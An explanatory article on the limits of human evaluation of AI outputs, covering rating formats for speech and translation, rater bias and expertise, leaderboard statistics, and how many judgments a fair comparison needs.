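# The limits of human evaluation of AI outputs: cost, subjectivity, inconsistent raters and cherry-picking

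## How do people score AI outputs?

In human evaluation of AI outputs, people read, watch or listen to what an AI system produces and record how good it is. Researchers use it for translations, summaries, chatbot replies, images, video and synthetic speech, mostly where no answer key exists. For example, there are many good ways to read a sentence aloud. The person who judges is called a rater, though papers also use annotator, evaluator or listener. An item is an output, or pair of outputs, that a rater judges, and a system is a model that produces the outputs.

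A research team comparing two text-to-speech systems, A and B, might give both the same 50 sentences, producing 100 audio clips. Before anyone listens, the team evens out the volume, since loudness affects how natural a voice sounds, then removes the systems' names and shuffles the clips. It must also decide what to ask the raters.

### Four formats

In the simplest format, a rater hears one clip and grades it from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent). The system's Mean Opinion Score (MOS) is the average over all raters and clips. The method comes from telephone engineering, and the International Telecommunication Union's standard for it, *Methods for subjective determination of transmission quality* (1996), is still in force. If 20 raters grade all 100 clips, each system collects 1,000 grades, and the team might report 3.9 for A and 3.7 for B.

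Those two scores can be compared only with each other. Cooper, Le Maguer and colleagues (2025), in *Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech*, tell reviewers that a single MOS means little in isolation and can't be meaningfully compared with a MOS from another paper. One reason is that raters tend to spread their grades over the whole scale whatever the quality of the clips, which researchers call range-equalizing bias. B's 3.7 might have been 4.2 if it had been tested alongside worse systems. The scale also separates the best systems poorly. In the experiments of *MUSHRA-1S* (2025), 1-to-5 scores bunched together for high-quality systems that a finer test, MUSHRA, could still tell apart. MUSHRA lets a rater play several versions of one sentence side by side, including a real recording and usually a deliberately spoiled one, and score each from 0 to 100.

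In a pairwise comparison, the rater hears systems A and B read the same sentence and picks the better one, or grades the difference from −3 to +3, which gives a comparative MOS. This reveals small differences more easily than separate grades do. However, *SAM Audio* (2025), a paper on a model that separates sounds, points out that a preference test alone doesn't show whether an output is good enough to deploy. For example, one system still wins if both garble every surname. The number of pairings also grows quickly, from 1 for two systems to 190 for twenty.

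Grades and comparisons can produce different winners. In *TTSDS2* (Minixhofer, Klejch and Bell, 2025), 200 raters judged 20 speech systems in both formats. E2-TTS had the highest mean opinion score (MOS), 3.41 against 3.36 for Vevo. In comparisons with real recordings, Vevo came out ahead, at +0.08 against −0.23 for E2-TTS. The margins of error overlap in both formats, so the test does not settle which system is better, but if a team published only one format, the reported winner would depend on which one it chose.

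The scoring format may also affect how text models rank. Popp, Keck and colleagues, in *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, used four formats to collect judgments of the same eight texts from four language models. GPT-4 ranked first overall and Mistral last in every format. Luminous-Base ranked second in pairwise comparison, while Llama ranked second in the other three. Only five people used each format, and each group was different, so some of the change in ranking may come from the raters.

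The team can also ask raters to list faults instead of giving a verdict. In machine translation, raters highlight the wrong stretches of a text and grade how serious each error is. *Automatic Labelling of Speech Translation Errors* (2026) describes this format, Error Span Annotation, as easy for raters to learn, and the WMT translation campaigns use it widely. *Rethinking MUSHRA* (Varadhan, Gulati and colleagues, 2024) introduces a scoresheet for speech, on which raters count mispronunciations, unnatural pauses, digital artefacts, sudden changes of energy and skipped words, and grade liveliness, voice quality and rhythm from 0 to 100. A formula weights each entry and combines them into one score. If a team deducted, say, 20 points for a skipped word and 5 for a mild mispronunciation, a clip in which A skips one word and mildly mispronounces another would lose 25.

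The sheet shows developers what to fix, which a MOS does not. Compared with ordinary MUSHRA, it narrowed the spread of scores by 43% in Hindi and 53% in Tamil, but took nearly twice as long. In English, a version of the sheet did not significantly narrow the spread. A narrow spread is also not evidence that the weights are right. Somebody has to decide how many mild mispronunciations are as bad as one skipped word, and the researchers suggest that a system for audiobooks might need more weight on liveliness and rhythm.

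In the last format, raters judge whether a voice is human or synthetic instead of rating its quality. *The State Of TTS* (Varadhan, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) calls the share of synthetic clips that pass as human the Human Fooling Rate. The benchmark is the share of real recordings that raters took for human, which was only about 74% across three standard collections.

A system can earn a good preference score and still do worse than real speech on this test. StyleTTS2's developers had reported a comparative MOS of +0.28 on one of those collections, meaning that listeners slightly preferred it to real speech. On the same collection, raters in this test judged its speech to be human 61% of the time, compared with 78% for the real recordings. On a collection of more expressive voices, XTTS scored higher than the human speaker on MUSHRA, 76.6 to 74.8, but raters judged it to be human in 42%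 of trials, compared with 71% for the speaker. Two commercial systems did match the speaker on this test.

Some researchers play raters a real clip and a synthetic one and ask them to pick the real one, as in *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026), a study of the speech model Qwen3-TTS. A perfect imitation scores 50%, because raters can only guess, so fooling rates from paired clips are not comparable with those from single clips. Neither test measures whether a voice is pleasant or useful, and a bored, mumbling reading may easily pass as human.

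### From votes to a ranking

With two systems, the result of a pairwise test is a percentage. A public leaderboard may hold ninety, and a raw win rate would then flatter whichever system happened to meet weak opponents. The usual solution is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every system a strength and assumes that the probability of a win depends only on the difference between two strengths. On the scale that chess players know as Elo ratings, with $R$ for the strength,

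$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}$$

Suppose raters cast 500 votes on A and B, and A wins 290 of them, or 58%. The rating gap that fits this result is 400 × log₁₀(0.58/0.42), about 56 points. If ratings are centred on 1500, A is rated 1528 and B 1472. With more systems, a computer looks for the ratings that best fit all the votes.

TTS Arena's *Ranking* describes a public voting site where visitors vote without knowing which systems they hear. A system needs 100 votes to appear, and the site sorts by the lower end of each rating's confidence interval so that a few lucky wins cannot put a new system at the top.

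Ratings look more decisive than the votes used to calculate them. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Speech Arena Leaderboard* ranked 92 speech systems. The first was rated 1,229 and the second 1,227, each give or take 16 points. Under the rating formula, a two-point lead means winning 50.3% of comparisons. The tenth system was rated 1,173, which is 56 points below the first, so listeners would still prefer it to the first in about 42 of every 100 comparisons.

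A single strength also hides how performance varies with the kind of text. If A reads news better and B reads dialogue better, their ranking depends on how much of each the voters hear.

### What a score is made of

Suppose one rater gives A a 3 for sentence 17. The grade reflects A, but also the sentence and the rater. A simple model, which the rest of this account uses, adds the influences up:

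**observed score = quality of the system + difficulty of the item + severity of the rater + noise**

Difficulty and severity are negative when they lower a score. Suppose A's quality is 3.8. Sentence 17 is full of foreign names, which lowers the score by 0.4, and this rater always marks 0.6 lower than others, but that afternoon the rater is 0.2 more generous than usual. The resulting score is 3.0.

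Researchers use several related models. *A Simple Model for Subject Behavior in Subjective Experiments* (Li, Bampis and colleagues, 2020), a paper on video quality, describes each score as the sum of the clip's true quality, the rater's constant bias, and a random error that is larger for erratic raters. An analyst can then estimate all three and give erratic raters less weight. An earlier version, in *Recover Subjective Quality Scores from Noisy Measurements* (2016), also let the random error vary with the video's content.

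Random error is the easy kind to deal with, because averaging divides it by the square root of the number of independent scores. If it typically moves a single grade by one point, it moves the average of 25 grades by 0.2 points and the average of 100 by 0.1.

Averaging more grades does not remove systematic bias. If system A's raters all mark 0.6 too low and never hear system B, A's average will be 0.6 too low however many grades they give. It is better to have every rater score both systems on the same sentences, because subtracting B's scores from A's then cancels out rater severity and sentence difficulty.

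When raters don't all score the same outputs, an analyst can try to correct for each rater's severity afterwards. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) does this for a set of news summaries that 15 trained raters had scored for OpenAI. It uses a Rasch model, a tool from educational testing that estimates the quality of an output separately from the strictness of the criterion and the severity of the rater. Among the AI summarizers, T5 had the highest raw average. After the correction, two models that OpenAI had trained on human feedback moved above both T5 and the human-written summaries. One of the two had been scored by harsh raters. The new ranking mainly demonstrates the method, because the researchers had to fit the Rasch model to each summarizer separately and the corrected scores may not share one scale.

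No such correction can find a bias that all raters share. As Li and colleagues point out, adding half a point to the quality of every clip and subtracting half a point from every rater's bias leaves the model's predicted scores unchanged. It is therefore impossible to tell from the scores alone whether the clips are excellent and the raters harsh, or the clips mediocre and the raters fair. Analysts get around this by assuming that the raters' biases cancel out. Agreement statistics such as kappa and alpha can't detect a shared bias either, because raters with the same bias agree with one another.

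A bias that shifts the scores of two outputs equally doesn't change their order, but one that favours either output can distort the comparison. Varadhan and colleagues seem to have found such a bias in their Hindi speech tests. In an ordinary MUSHRA test, 113 raters scored 100 sentences each. They gave the real recordings an average of 84.2 and the best synthetic voice 67.7, with a statistical uncertainty of about 0.4 points. Yet when other raters compared the same voice with the recordings directly, without knowing which was which, they judged the two almost equal (−0.10 on a scale from −3 to +3). The researchers think that because MUSHRA labels one clip "reference", raters mark down whatever differs from it, even when it sounds just as good. Collecting more than 11,000 scores per voice had reduced the random error but not this bias. When the label was removed, the gap fell from 16.5 points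 to 7.6.

### Who the raters are

Many raters are crowd workers, who take short paid tasks through an online marketplace. Minixhofer and colleagues recruited theirs on Prolific and admitted only native speakers from Britain and the United States. They told the raters to wear headphones in a quiet room, and excluded those who failed attention checks. Researchers can recruit many crowd workers quickly, but they cannot see whether each one is working in a quiet room.

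Some evaluations train their raters first. For the Hindi and Tamil tests, agencies recruited native speakers, who attended training sessions and scored five practice items before the real ones. School-testing companies keep large pools of career raters. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish note that AI developers mostly hire from crowd platforms or for temporary projects, and that in a small pool a few unusual raters can seriously distort the results. Even after training, some of the 15 people who scored the OpenAI summaries were consistently harsher than others.

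Small studies often recruit whoever is nearby, including the researchers' own colleagues. Colleagues may be skilled listeners, but they may also recognise the typical faults of synthetic speech or guess which system is the lab's own. The Qwen3-TTS study used three entry-level annotators from a single workplace, choosing beginners so that familiarity with such faults would not bias their answers. In *Entropy-Guided GRVQ for Ultra-Low Bitrate Neural Speech Codec* (2026), a paper on speech compression, eight experienced listeners scored eight sentences. Panels this small can detect a large difference in sound quality, but they provide weak evidence about listeners in general.

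Visitors to public voting sites are the largest group of raters, and researchers know the least about them. They volunteer, and they listen on their own equipment. One such site, TTS Arena, excludes votes that its anti-fraud system flags and votes on sentences that visitors typed in.

The best group of raters depends on who will use the product. Under Cooper and colleagues' guidelines, if A and B are voices for language learners, the raters should include language learners, whose idea of a good voice may well differ from a sound engineer's.

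## Why are human judgments treated as the ground truth?

A ground truth is the answer against which researchers check other measurements. For translations, synthetic voices and generated pictures, they usually use human ratings, because the quality of these outputs is understood in terms of how people perceive them. A voice is natural if it sounds natural to the people who hear it, so no instrument could show that a voice is natural when every listener finds it robotic.

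Such outputs also have no answer key. Freitag, Foster and colleagues point out in *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) that one Chinese sentence may have dozens of good English translations, and that the full set is usually unknown. A program that compares a new translation word by word with a single reference translation will mark down a good translation that uses other words.

Developers still want automatic measures, because a program can score each new version of a system cheaply. But they trust a measure only if its scores agree with people's. Borji's (2018) survey of measures for generated images, *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures*, lists agreement with human judgments as one of seven requirements for a measure. WMT, the yearly contest between translation systems, bases its final ranking on human ratings. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*,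 Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) released a ranking based on automatic metrics and said that a more reliable human evaluation would replace it. They were concerned, among other things, that some systems write many candidate translations and keep the one that an automatic metric scores highest. Such a system may score well on similar metrics regardless of what readers think of its translations.

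Speech researchers have the same worry. They often measure intelligibility by word error rate, the share of words a speech recogniser gets wrong when it transcribes a synthetic clip. According to Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *Position*, a paper on evaluating text-to-speech, voices trained to lower this rate tend to become monotonous. The usual measure of intonation compares only pitch and ignores rhythm and stress. Either measure can improve while the speech gets worse, and developers find that out by asking listeners.

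### How rating errors spread

To validate a metric, researchers rank several systems twice, once by the metric and once by human ratings, and compare the two orders. One common statistic is Kendall's tau:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

A tau of 1 means that the two rankings are identical, and −1 that one is the reverse of the other.

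Suppose the true order of four systems is A, B, C, D, but careless raters put C above B. A metric that produces the true order agrees with the raters on five of the six pairs, so its Kendall's tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. A metric that repeats the raters' mistake gets a perfect 1. Researchers who trust the ratings will pick the worse metric, and developers who use it to choose between two versions of a system may choose the wrong one. Language models that act as judges have the same problem, because researchers check them against human ratings too.

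Some metrics learn directly from human ratings. Speech researchers train models on listeners' grades to predict the Mean Opinion Score of a new clip. Yang and colleagues warn that these predictions get much worse on kinds of audio missing from the training data. For example, the popular DNSMOS learned from recordings cleaned by noise-removal software, yet researchers often use it to grade synthetic speech. Most such models also give no margin of error.

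### Professional translators re-score WMT 2020

Freitag and colleagues at Google showed how much can depend on the ratings. In 2020, WMT had collected scores from 0 to 100. Researchers and translators scored the English-to-German translations. For Chinese to English, crowd workers compared each output with a human translation, without consulting the Chinese source text.

The Google team hired six professional translators for each language pair to rescore the same material. They worked through ten versions of the same news articles without knowing who or what had produced each. Three of the German versions and two of the English ones were human translations. Three translators marked each segment, usually a sentence, with the whole article in view.

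They used Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), which resembles the Error Span Annotation described earlier but also records each error's type. A major error, one that could mislead the reader, adds 5 points. A minor one adds 1, or 0.1 if it is only punctuation. A segment too garbled to analyse gets 25. If a translation gets a company's name wrong, contains an awkward phrase and misplaces a comma without changing the meaning, its score is 6.1. The system's score is the average over all segments, and lower is better.

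The team also collected simple grades from 0 to 6, both from crowd workers and from a second group of professionals. The table gives the rank of each human translation, and of the best machine, under all four methods. The last column also shows the error points.

| Translation | Original WMT | Crowd, 0–6 | Professionals, 0–6 | Professionals, MQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *English–German* | | | | |
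| Human B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 (0.75) |
| Human A | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 (0.91) |
| Human P | 10 | 5 | 3 | 3 (1.41) |
| Best machine (Tohoku) | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 (2.02) |
| *Chinese–English* | | | | |
| Human A | no score | 2 | 1 | 1 (3.43) |
| Human B | 9 | 7 | 2 | 2 (3.62) |
| Best machine (VolcTrans) | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 (5.03) |

In the original Chinese–English ranking, a human translation came ninth, behind every machine. The professionals put both human translations at the top by a wide margin. Human P, which had come last in German, was a free translation that linguists made by rewording an existing one as much as they could. Freitag and colleagues think crowd workers prefer literal translations because they are easier to check.

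The new raters differed from the old ones in both expertise and method, but the 0–6 grades help to separate the two. Professionals also ranked the human translations first when using these simple grades, while crowd workers using the same scale did not, so expertise seems to explain most of the new ranking. Marking errors widened the gap between human and machine translations and traced it mainly to mistranslated words and phrases.

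The new scores also changed which metrics looked good. The metrics entered in that year's contest had an average tau of 0.44 for German and 0.31 for English when compared with the original WMT scores, and 0.64 and 0.44 when compared with the professionals' scores. Almost all of them agreed with the professionals better than the original human scores did. Researchers who trusted the original scores would have blamed the metrics for disagreements that were largely the raters' fault.

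For simple metrics that count overlapping words or letters, the Chinese–English figure fell instead, from 0.51 against the crowd workers to 0.34 against the professionals, possibly because both the crowd workers and these metrics compared each output with a human translation. But with so few systems to rank, differences of this size may be due to chance.

These correlations cover only the machine translations. When the researchers added the human ones, the average agreement with the professionals fell to 0.12 for German and 0.16 for English. The metrics ranked the machines in roughly the right order, but they did not reliably rank the better human translations above the machine translations.

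### Translation after 2020

In 2023, WMT stopped using crowd workers who rated output against a human translation and moved to professional annotators who read the source text. Machine translation also improved. Kim, Park and Kim (2026) reexamined WMT's error-marked evaluations in *REBEAL* and found that a human translation ranked first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023. In the three pairs from 2024, the human translations ranked between second and ninth. The human lead that Freitag and colleagues measured is therefore specific to the systems of 2020.

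This also affects metrics, because many of them score a translation by comparing it with a human one, called the reference. Raters had marked at least one error in between 19% and 87% of the reference segments, depending on the language pair. To test the effect of such errors, Kim and colleagues added some to good references, for instance by replacing the name of a little-known painter with Pablo Picasso's, and then scored the same translations against the original and altered versions. No metric handled swapped names reliably. The swaps reversed the order of up to eight of the 36 pairs in a ranking of nine systems. Native speakers who saw the source text and both versions of the reference preferred the original 99.8% of the time, across all the kinds of error added.

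The number of errors raters find depends heavily on how carefully they look. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026) had 13 professional translators score the human translation and the seven best machine translations from WMT's 2024 English–Russian contest. The professionals spent a median of 6.3 minutes on each translated segment, while WMT's raters had spent 34 seconds. They marked 4.66 errors per segment, about seven times as many as the WMT raters' 0.65. A control group of native Russian speakers with good English, who didn't need to be translators, used WMT's format. They took about two and a half minutes per segment and marked 3.34 errors. This group and the WMT raters followed nearly the same procedure, so most of the difference between them must come from who the raters were and how long they took.

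The professionals caught 90% of the errors that WMT's raters had marked, while WMT's raters caught only 21% of the errors the professionals marked. Two automatic tools caught 33% and 44% of them, so, as in 2020, software came closer to the careful experts than the official human raters did. Some of the professionals' additional marks may reflect taste, since a translator with time to spare may mark more than errors. A tool that highlights more text will also hit more errors by chance.

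The professionals gave separate scores out of 100 for accuracy and fluency. Two machines, Dubformer and Claude 3.5, beat the human translation on accuracy, with 83.7 and 82.4 against 80.8. The human translation was the most fluent, at 87.1 against 84.1 for Dubformer. When the researchers added up the severity of all errors, the three were statistically tied. So even when the rater is an expert, whether machines have overtaken human translators depends on how much weight the rater gives to each quality. Most of the researchers work at Yandex, whose system came fourth on total error severity.

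### Impressions and facts

The argument for human ratings is hard to fault when the qualities being measured are naturalness and liking. If most listeners prefer voice A under fair conditions, no further fact could prove them wrong. A test can still fail to capture what they hear. In the Hindi speech tests described earlier, removing the label "reference" from the real recording halved its lead over the best synthetic voice. The solution was a better listening test, which still used listeners' judgments as the standard.

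Factual accuracy is different, because a statement is true or false whatever readers think of it, so raters' judgments can be checked. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo did so in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023). They collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by language models. One group of crowd workers gave each text an overall grade from 1 to 5, and another group marked ten kinds of error. The researchers then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall grade. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it the most. False statements, and statements that misrepresented the material in the request, lowered it far less. A chatbot that always answers and is sometimes wrong could therefore get better grades than one that declines when it doesn't know.

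Asking raters directly about facts did not solve the problem. In a second experiment, the researchers gave the models hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively or cautiously. Crowd workers, who were told to look things up on Wikipedia or Google, marked factual errors, and the researchers also checked a sample. Both sets of figures exclude refusals.

| Style of answer | Factual errors found by crowd workers | Factual errors found by the researchers |
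|---|---|---|
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |

The two columns rank the styles in opposite orders, so anyone who used the crowd workers' figures to choose the most accurate style would have chosen the least accurate. The researchers checked only about 60 answers in each style and expected a particular result, so the order in their column may partly reflect chance or expectation. But the gap between the columns in the first two rows is much too large to be chance. The models are from 2023, but the experiment mainly tests readers, and there is little reason to think that readers are now less easily swayed by style.

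One explanation from psychology is that people are more likely to believe a statement that is easy to read, and that a good overall impression influences their judgment of each separate quality (the halo effect). Elangovan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework*, apply both findings to language models, whose text is nearly always easy to read. Of 19 papers they sampled from leading medical journals, nine had measured the correctness or completeness of a model's answers by asking people for a rating on an agreement scale. Elangovan and colleagues recommend splitting an answer into single claims and checking each one. A rater who has to decide whether the maximum daily dose is 4 grams is less likely to be swayed by the surrounding prose.

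### Variety and copying

A rater who sees one output at a time can't judge properties that belong to a whole set of outputs. Researchers ran into this problem with generative adversarial networks (GANs), a leading type of image generator in the late 2010s. In a GAN, two neural networks train against each other, as one makes pictures and the other tries to tell them from real photographs.

A GAN can learn to make only a few of the kinds of picture in its training data, a fault known as mode dropping. For example, a generator trained on photographs of a hundred dog breeds might make only labradors, each of which may look perfect. Borji notes that mode dropping generally makes individual pictures look better, because the generator can concentrate on a few common cases. Human ratings of the pictures may therefore rise as the generator gets worse.

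Copying is just as hard for raters to see. A program that stored its training photographs and returned them would fool every rater, because the pictures would be real. Showing raters more pictures helps only a little. *On the Implicit Assumptions of GANs* (2018) points out that nobody can hold thousands of training images in mind and notice which kinds are missing from the output. Researchers often print each generated picture beside the most similar training photograph, but Borji explains that this check is weak because the software usually compares pictures pixel by pixel. If a generator copies a photograph and shifts it slightly to one side, the software may pick a different photograph as the closest match, and the copy will pass as original.

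Measures that work on whole sets can find these faults. One counts near-duplicates in a batch, based on the birthday paradox. If a generator can make only 10,000 different pictures, all equally likely, a batch of 118 has about an even chance of containing a repeat. A follow-up survey, also called *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2021), lists newer measures for detecting copying.

Researchers can't validate measures of variety against ratings of single pictures. If a measure penalised the labrador generator, its scores would conflict with those of raters who had admired every labrador, and it would look like a bad measure by the usual test. As one alternative, researchers can test the measure on artificial data, such as drawings of simple shapes, where they know exactly how much variety there should be.

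### Whose judgment?

A claim that people can't tell machine writing from human writing is about the particular people who were asked. Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, asked 780 crowd workers to read five stories, news articles or recipes each and say whether a person or a machine had written them. The workers were right 57.9% of the time with texts from GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and 49.9% of the time with texts from its successor GPT-3, which is no better than guessing.

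The researchers then gave another 1,170 people one of three short trainings. Some got written advice, some practised on three texts and saw the answers, and some compared three pairs of human and machine texts. Practice worked best, but it raised accuracy only to 55%, and the gain was not statistically significant for stories, news or recipes taken separately. The reasons people gave for their judgments help explain the low accuracy. Before training, nearly half of the reasons concerned form, such as spelling or style, and only a quarter concerned content. One person believed that AI usually "has terrible grammer". After practice, half of the reasons concerned content, but accuracy was still close to chance.

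Later tests with other raters had very different results. In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025), expert annotators working in several languages identified the source of about 9,000 texts with 87.6% accuracy, although the machine texts came from much newer models such as GPT-4o. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) reports that people who often write with language models identify machine text very accurately without any training. They notice its typical words and sentence patterns, as well as its tone and lack of originality.

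Experience is probably not the only reason for the change. Clark and colleagues had GPT-3 continue from samples of human writing, while modern chatbots have their own style, which regular users may learn to spot. Both 2025 studies also predate the current models. Still, the 2021 result showed only that crowd workers paid $1.25 to read five short passages could not tell machine text from human text, not that the two were indistinguishable in general.

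Intended users are better judges than experts of whether they like a product, as with the voices for language learners mentioned earlier. But they can't judge everything that matters to them. A Russian reader who knows no English can say whether a translated manual reads well, but not whether it gives the right voltage. Users can also misjudge what works for them. Elangovan and colleagues cite an experiment in which people preferred a two-level computer menu, although they worked faster and made fewer mistakes with a one-level menu. They suggest measuring how much time an email-drafting tool saves as well as asking whether people like its drafts.

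A publisher of translated manuals would therefore need at least two groups of raters. Professional translators could check the meaning, and ordinary readers could judge the wording. To find out whether the manual works, the publisher would have to watch some of those readers try to use the machine with it.

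## How many judgments does a fair comparison need, and what do they cost?

The number of judgments a fair comparison needs depends mostly on how close the two systems are in quality.

Suppose that if every intended listener compared voices A and B on every sentence, they would choose A 56% of the time. The preference margin, δ, is the distance from one half, here 0.06. The team sees only a sample of n votes, and A's share of them typically differs from 56% by about 0.5/√n, the standard error, due to chance. With 100 votes, the standard error is about 5 percentage points.

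By convention, researchers declare a winner only when its share is at least 1.96 standard errors from one half, because two equally good systems would produce so large a gap in only 5% of tests. They also want a good chance of finding a difference that exists. Statisticians call this chance the power of the test, and a common target is 90%. To reach it, the true margin has to exceed the threshold by another 1.28 standard errors, so that the result falls short in only one test in ten. This gives

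$$\delta = (1.96 + 1.28)\times\frac{0.5}{\sqrt{n}} \quad\text{and so}\quad n \approx \frac{2.63}{\delta^2}$$

| True win rate | Preference margin | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.20 | 66 |
| 60% | 0.10 | 263 |
| 56% | 0.06 | 731 |
| 55% | 0.05 | about 1,050 |
| 52% | 0.02 | about 6,600 |
| 51% | 0.01 | about 26,000 |

Because the formula squares the margin, halving the margin quadruples the number of votes needed. The top two systems on the speech leaderboard described earlier were two rating points apart, which corresponds to a 50.3% win rate for the higher-rated system. Confirming that lead in direct comparisons would take about 300,000 votes.

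### Inconclusive results

A team that stops at 100 votes will detect a 56% win rate in only about 22% of tests. In the rest, it will find no significant difference, but that doesn't show that the two voices are equally good. If voice A wins 52 of 100 votes, the 95% confidence interval for its true win rate runs from about 42% to 62%, so either voice could be clearly better.

To show that two systems are practically equal, a team has to state in advance the largest difference it would ignore and collect enough votes to rule out anything larger. If it would ignore win rates between 48% and 52%, it needs about 2,400 votes, even if the votes split exactly in half.

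Small tests also exaggerate the differences they do find. With 100 votes, a win is significant only if the winner gets about 60 of them. If A's true win rate is 56%, every significant win for A overstates its margin by about two thirds or more.

### How close are real systems?

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) measured preference margins in several public collections of votes. The main collection comes from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors put a question to two anonymous chatbots and pick the better reply. Lee left out ties and used the 34 pairs of chatbots that still had at least 200 votes. He drew random samples of different sizes and counted how often a standard test picked out a winner, to see how the chance of finding a difference grew with the number of votes.

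Six of the 34 pairs (17.6%) had margins of 0.10 or less, with a median of 0.072. A margin of 0.072 requires about 500 decisive votes. Visitors declare more ties when two chatbots are close. Ties make up about a fifth of votes in those cases, so the total including ties would be nearer 640. Pairs that looked close after their first 50 votes still looked close after 200.

Most pairs were much easier to separate. The median margin across all 34 pairs was 0.32, meaning one chatbot won 82% of the time, and 26 votes would be enough to show it. A developer comparing a new version of a model with the previous one should expect a much smaller margin.

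Lee found margins of 0.10 or less in 14.2% of 5,016 image comparisons and in 41% of 66 pairs of code-writing models, even though raters could run the code. These figures are less reliable because Lee included comparisons with as few as ten votes. With ten votes, two equally good systems would show a margin above 0.10 about a third of the time. A system with a true win rate of 70% would appear nearly tied about as often.

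A team might need fewer votes if it concentrates on the prompts that separate the systems best. Suppose A and B are equally good at nine kinds of prompt, and A wins 80% of the time on a tenth. If all ten are equally common, A's overall win rate is 53%, and detecting that advantage takes about 2,900 votes. Detecting A's advantage on the tenth kind alone would take 29. Lee's procedure collects a few votes on every kind of prompt and the rest on the kinds with the largest apparent margins.

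But if A wins 53% of the time on every kind of prompt, no kind is more useful to collect votes on, and the search wastes some of them. Lee proves that when the advantage is spread out like this, no allocation does substantially better than following the natural mix of prompts. The advantage was spread out in most of the real data. When Lee replayed the Chatbot Arena votes, the search brought no improvement on average. On MT-Bench, a fixed set of test questions for chatbots, it raised the average chance of detecting a difference only from 6.7% to 8.1%. Even where the search succeeds, it shows that A is better at one kind of prompt, which may not be the kind users care about.

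Carefully chosen prompts can also help by making the better system win more consistently. For chatbots that people had compared on both MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, the variance of win rates from prompt to prompt was about 1.5 times as large in Chatbot Arena. With equal numbers of votes, differences were generally easier to detect on MT-Bench. The evidence is mixed, though, because the median margin across MT-Bench pairs was 0.285, slightly smaller than in Chatbot Arena. Results from chosen prompts may also not hold for the questions users actually ask.

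Lee recommends a pilot of 30 to 100 votes to estimate the margin before planning the full test. A pilot can reveal a large difference, but it gives little information about a small one. If A wins 56% of 50 votes, its true win rate could be between 42% and 70%, so the full test might need 66 votes or many thousands. It is safer to choose the smallest difference worth detecting and plan for that.

### Many ratings from one person

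The formula treats every vote as independent, but ratings from the same person are not. If a harsh rater grades 50 clips, their harshness enters the average 50 times. A thousand ratings from 20 people therefore contain less information than one rating each from a thousand people.

Camp, Kenter and colleagues (2023), in *MOS vs. AB*, measured this effect at Google by repeating 113 crowdsourced speech tests with the same material. Each test had about 1,000 clips or pairs of clips, with one rating for each. By the usual margin-of-error formula, a system's two mean opinion scores should have differed by 0.024 on average, but they differed by 0.068, 2.83 times as much. In pairwise tests with graded answers, the gap was 1.67 times as large as expected.

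Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of ratings, so a factor of 2.83 means that 1,000 ratings gave as much information as about 125 independent ones. In the pairwise tests, 1,000 ratings gave as much information as about 360 independent ones. The loss is probably smaller in pairwise tests because a harsh listener is harsh on both clips. If simple votes behave like the pairwise ratings, detecting a 56% win rate takes about 2,000 votes rather than 731.

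Analysts can get a more accurate margin of error by keeping each listener's ratings together. A computer simulates thousands of repeat tests by drawing real listeners at random, some more than once, with all their ratings, and measures how much the average varies. This method predicted differences of 0.069 for mean opinion scores and 0.045 for pairwise tests, close to the actual 0.068 and 0.050. When the researchers shuffled the ratings among listeners, the extra uncertainty disappeared, which confirms that it came from the listeners.

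Lee also checked for dependence among votes on the same prompt and found almost none. But over 99.9% of the prompts appeared only once for a given pair of chatbots, so the check had very few votes to compare. It also could not show whether some visitors had voted many times.

A better calculation only reveals the uncertainty. To reduce it, a team needs more people, each giving fewer ratings.

### More items or more raters per item?

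With money for 1,000 ratings, a team can collect one rating each for 1,000 items or ten each for 100. More items are usually better for finding out which system is better on average. Suppose the items are sentences, system A's lead over system B typically varies by half a point from one sentence to the next, and a single rating of that lead is typically off by one point. The standard error of the average lead is 0.035 with 1,000 sentences rated once, and 0.059 with 100 sentences rated ten times. Extra ratings of the same sentence average out only the raters' errors, while new sentences also average out the differences between sentences.

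A team that wants to measure disagreement needs more than one rating per reply, because a single rating can't show that a chatbot's reply offends 30% of people.

Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, studied this choice for models that predict how people will rate something, such as the toxicity of a comment. They simulated one model that imitates human raters perfectly and another with 30% of its answers scrambled, then looked for the smallest number of human ratings needed to tell them apart. The human ratings came from three real datasets on safety, toxicity and offensiveness.

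The best number of raters per item ranged from 1 to 100, depending on the dataset and the measure. For toxic comments, one rater each was best when the measure used only the most common answer. For chatbot conversations rated for safety, 100 raters each, the most the researchers tried, was best when the measure compared the whole spread of answers. With a budget of 1,000 ratings, that leaves only ten conversations, which can hardly represent everything people say to a chatbot.

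The researchers also ran a simulation that tracked who gave which rating. In the toxicity collection, the same people had rated all 20 comments in a batch. When the simulation kept these batches together, the number of ratings needed rose from 500 to 2,500 for several measures and doubled for others. These increases are approximate because the researchers tried only a few budget sizes.

This revises earlier advice from another 2026 study, in which Pandita and colleagues treated every rating as independent and concluded that 1,000 ratings or fewer could be enough, with more than ten per item. With the batches kept together, five of the eight measures needed more than 1,000 ratings.

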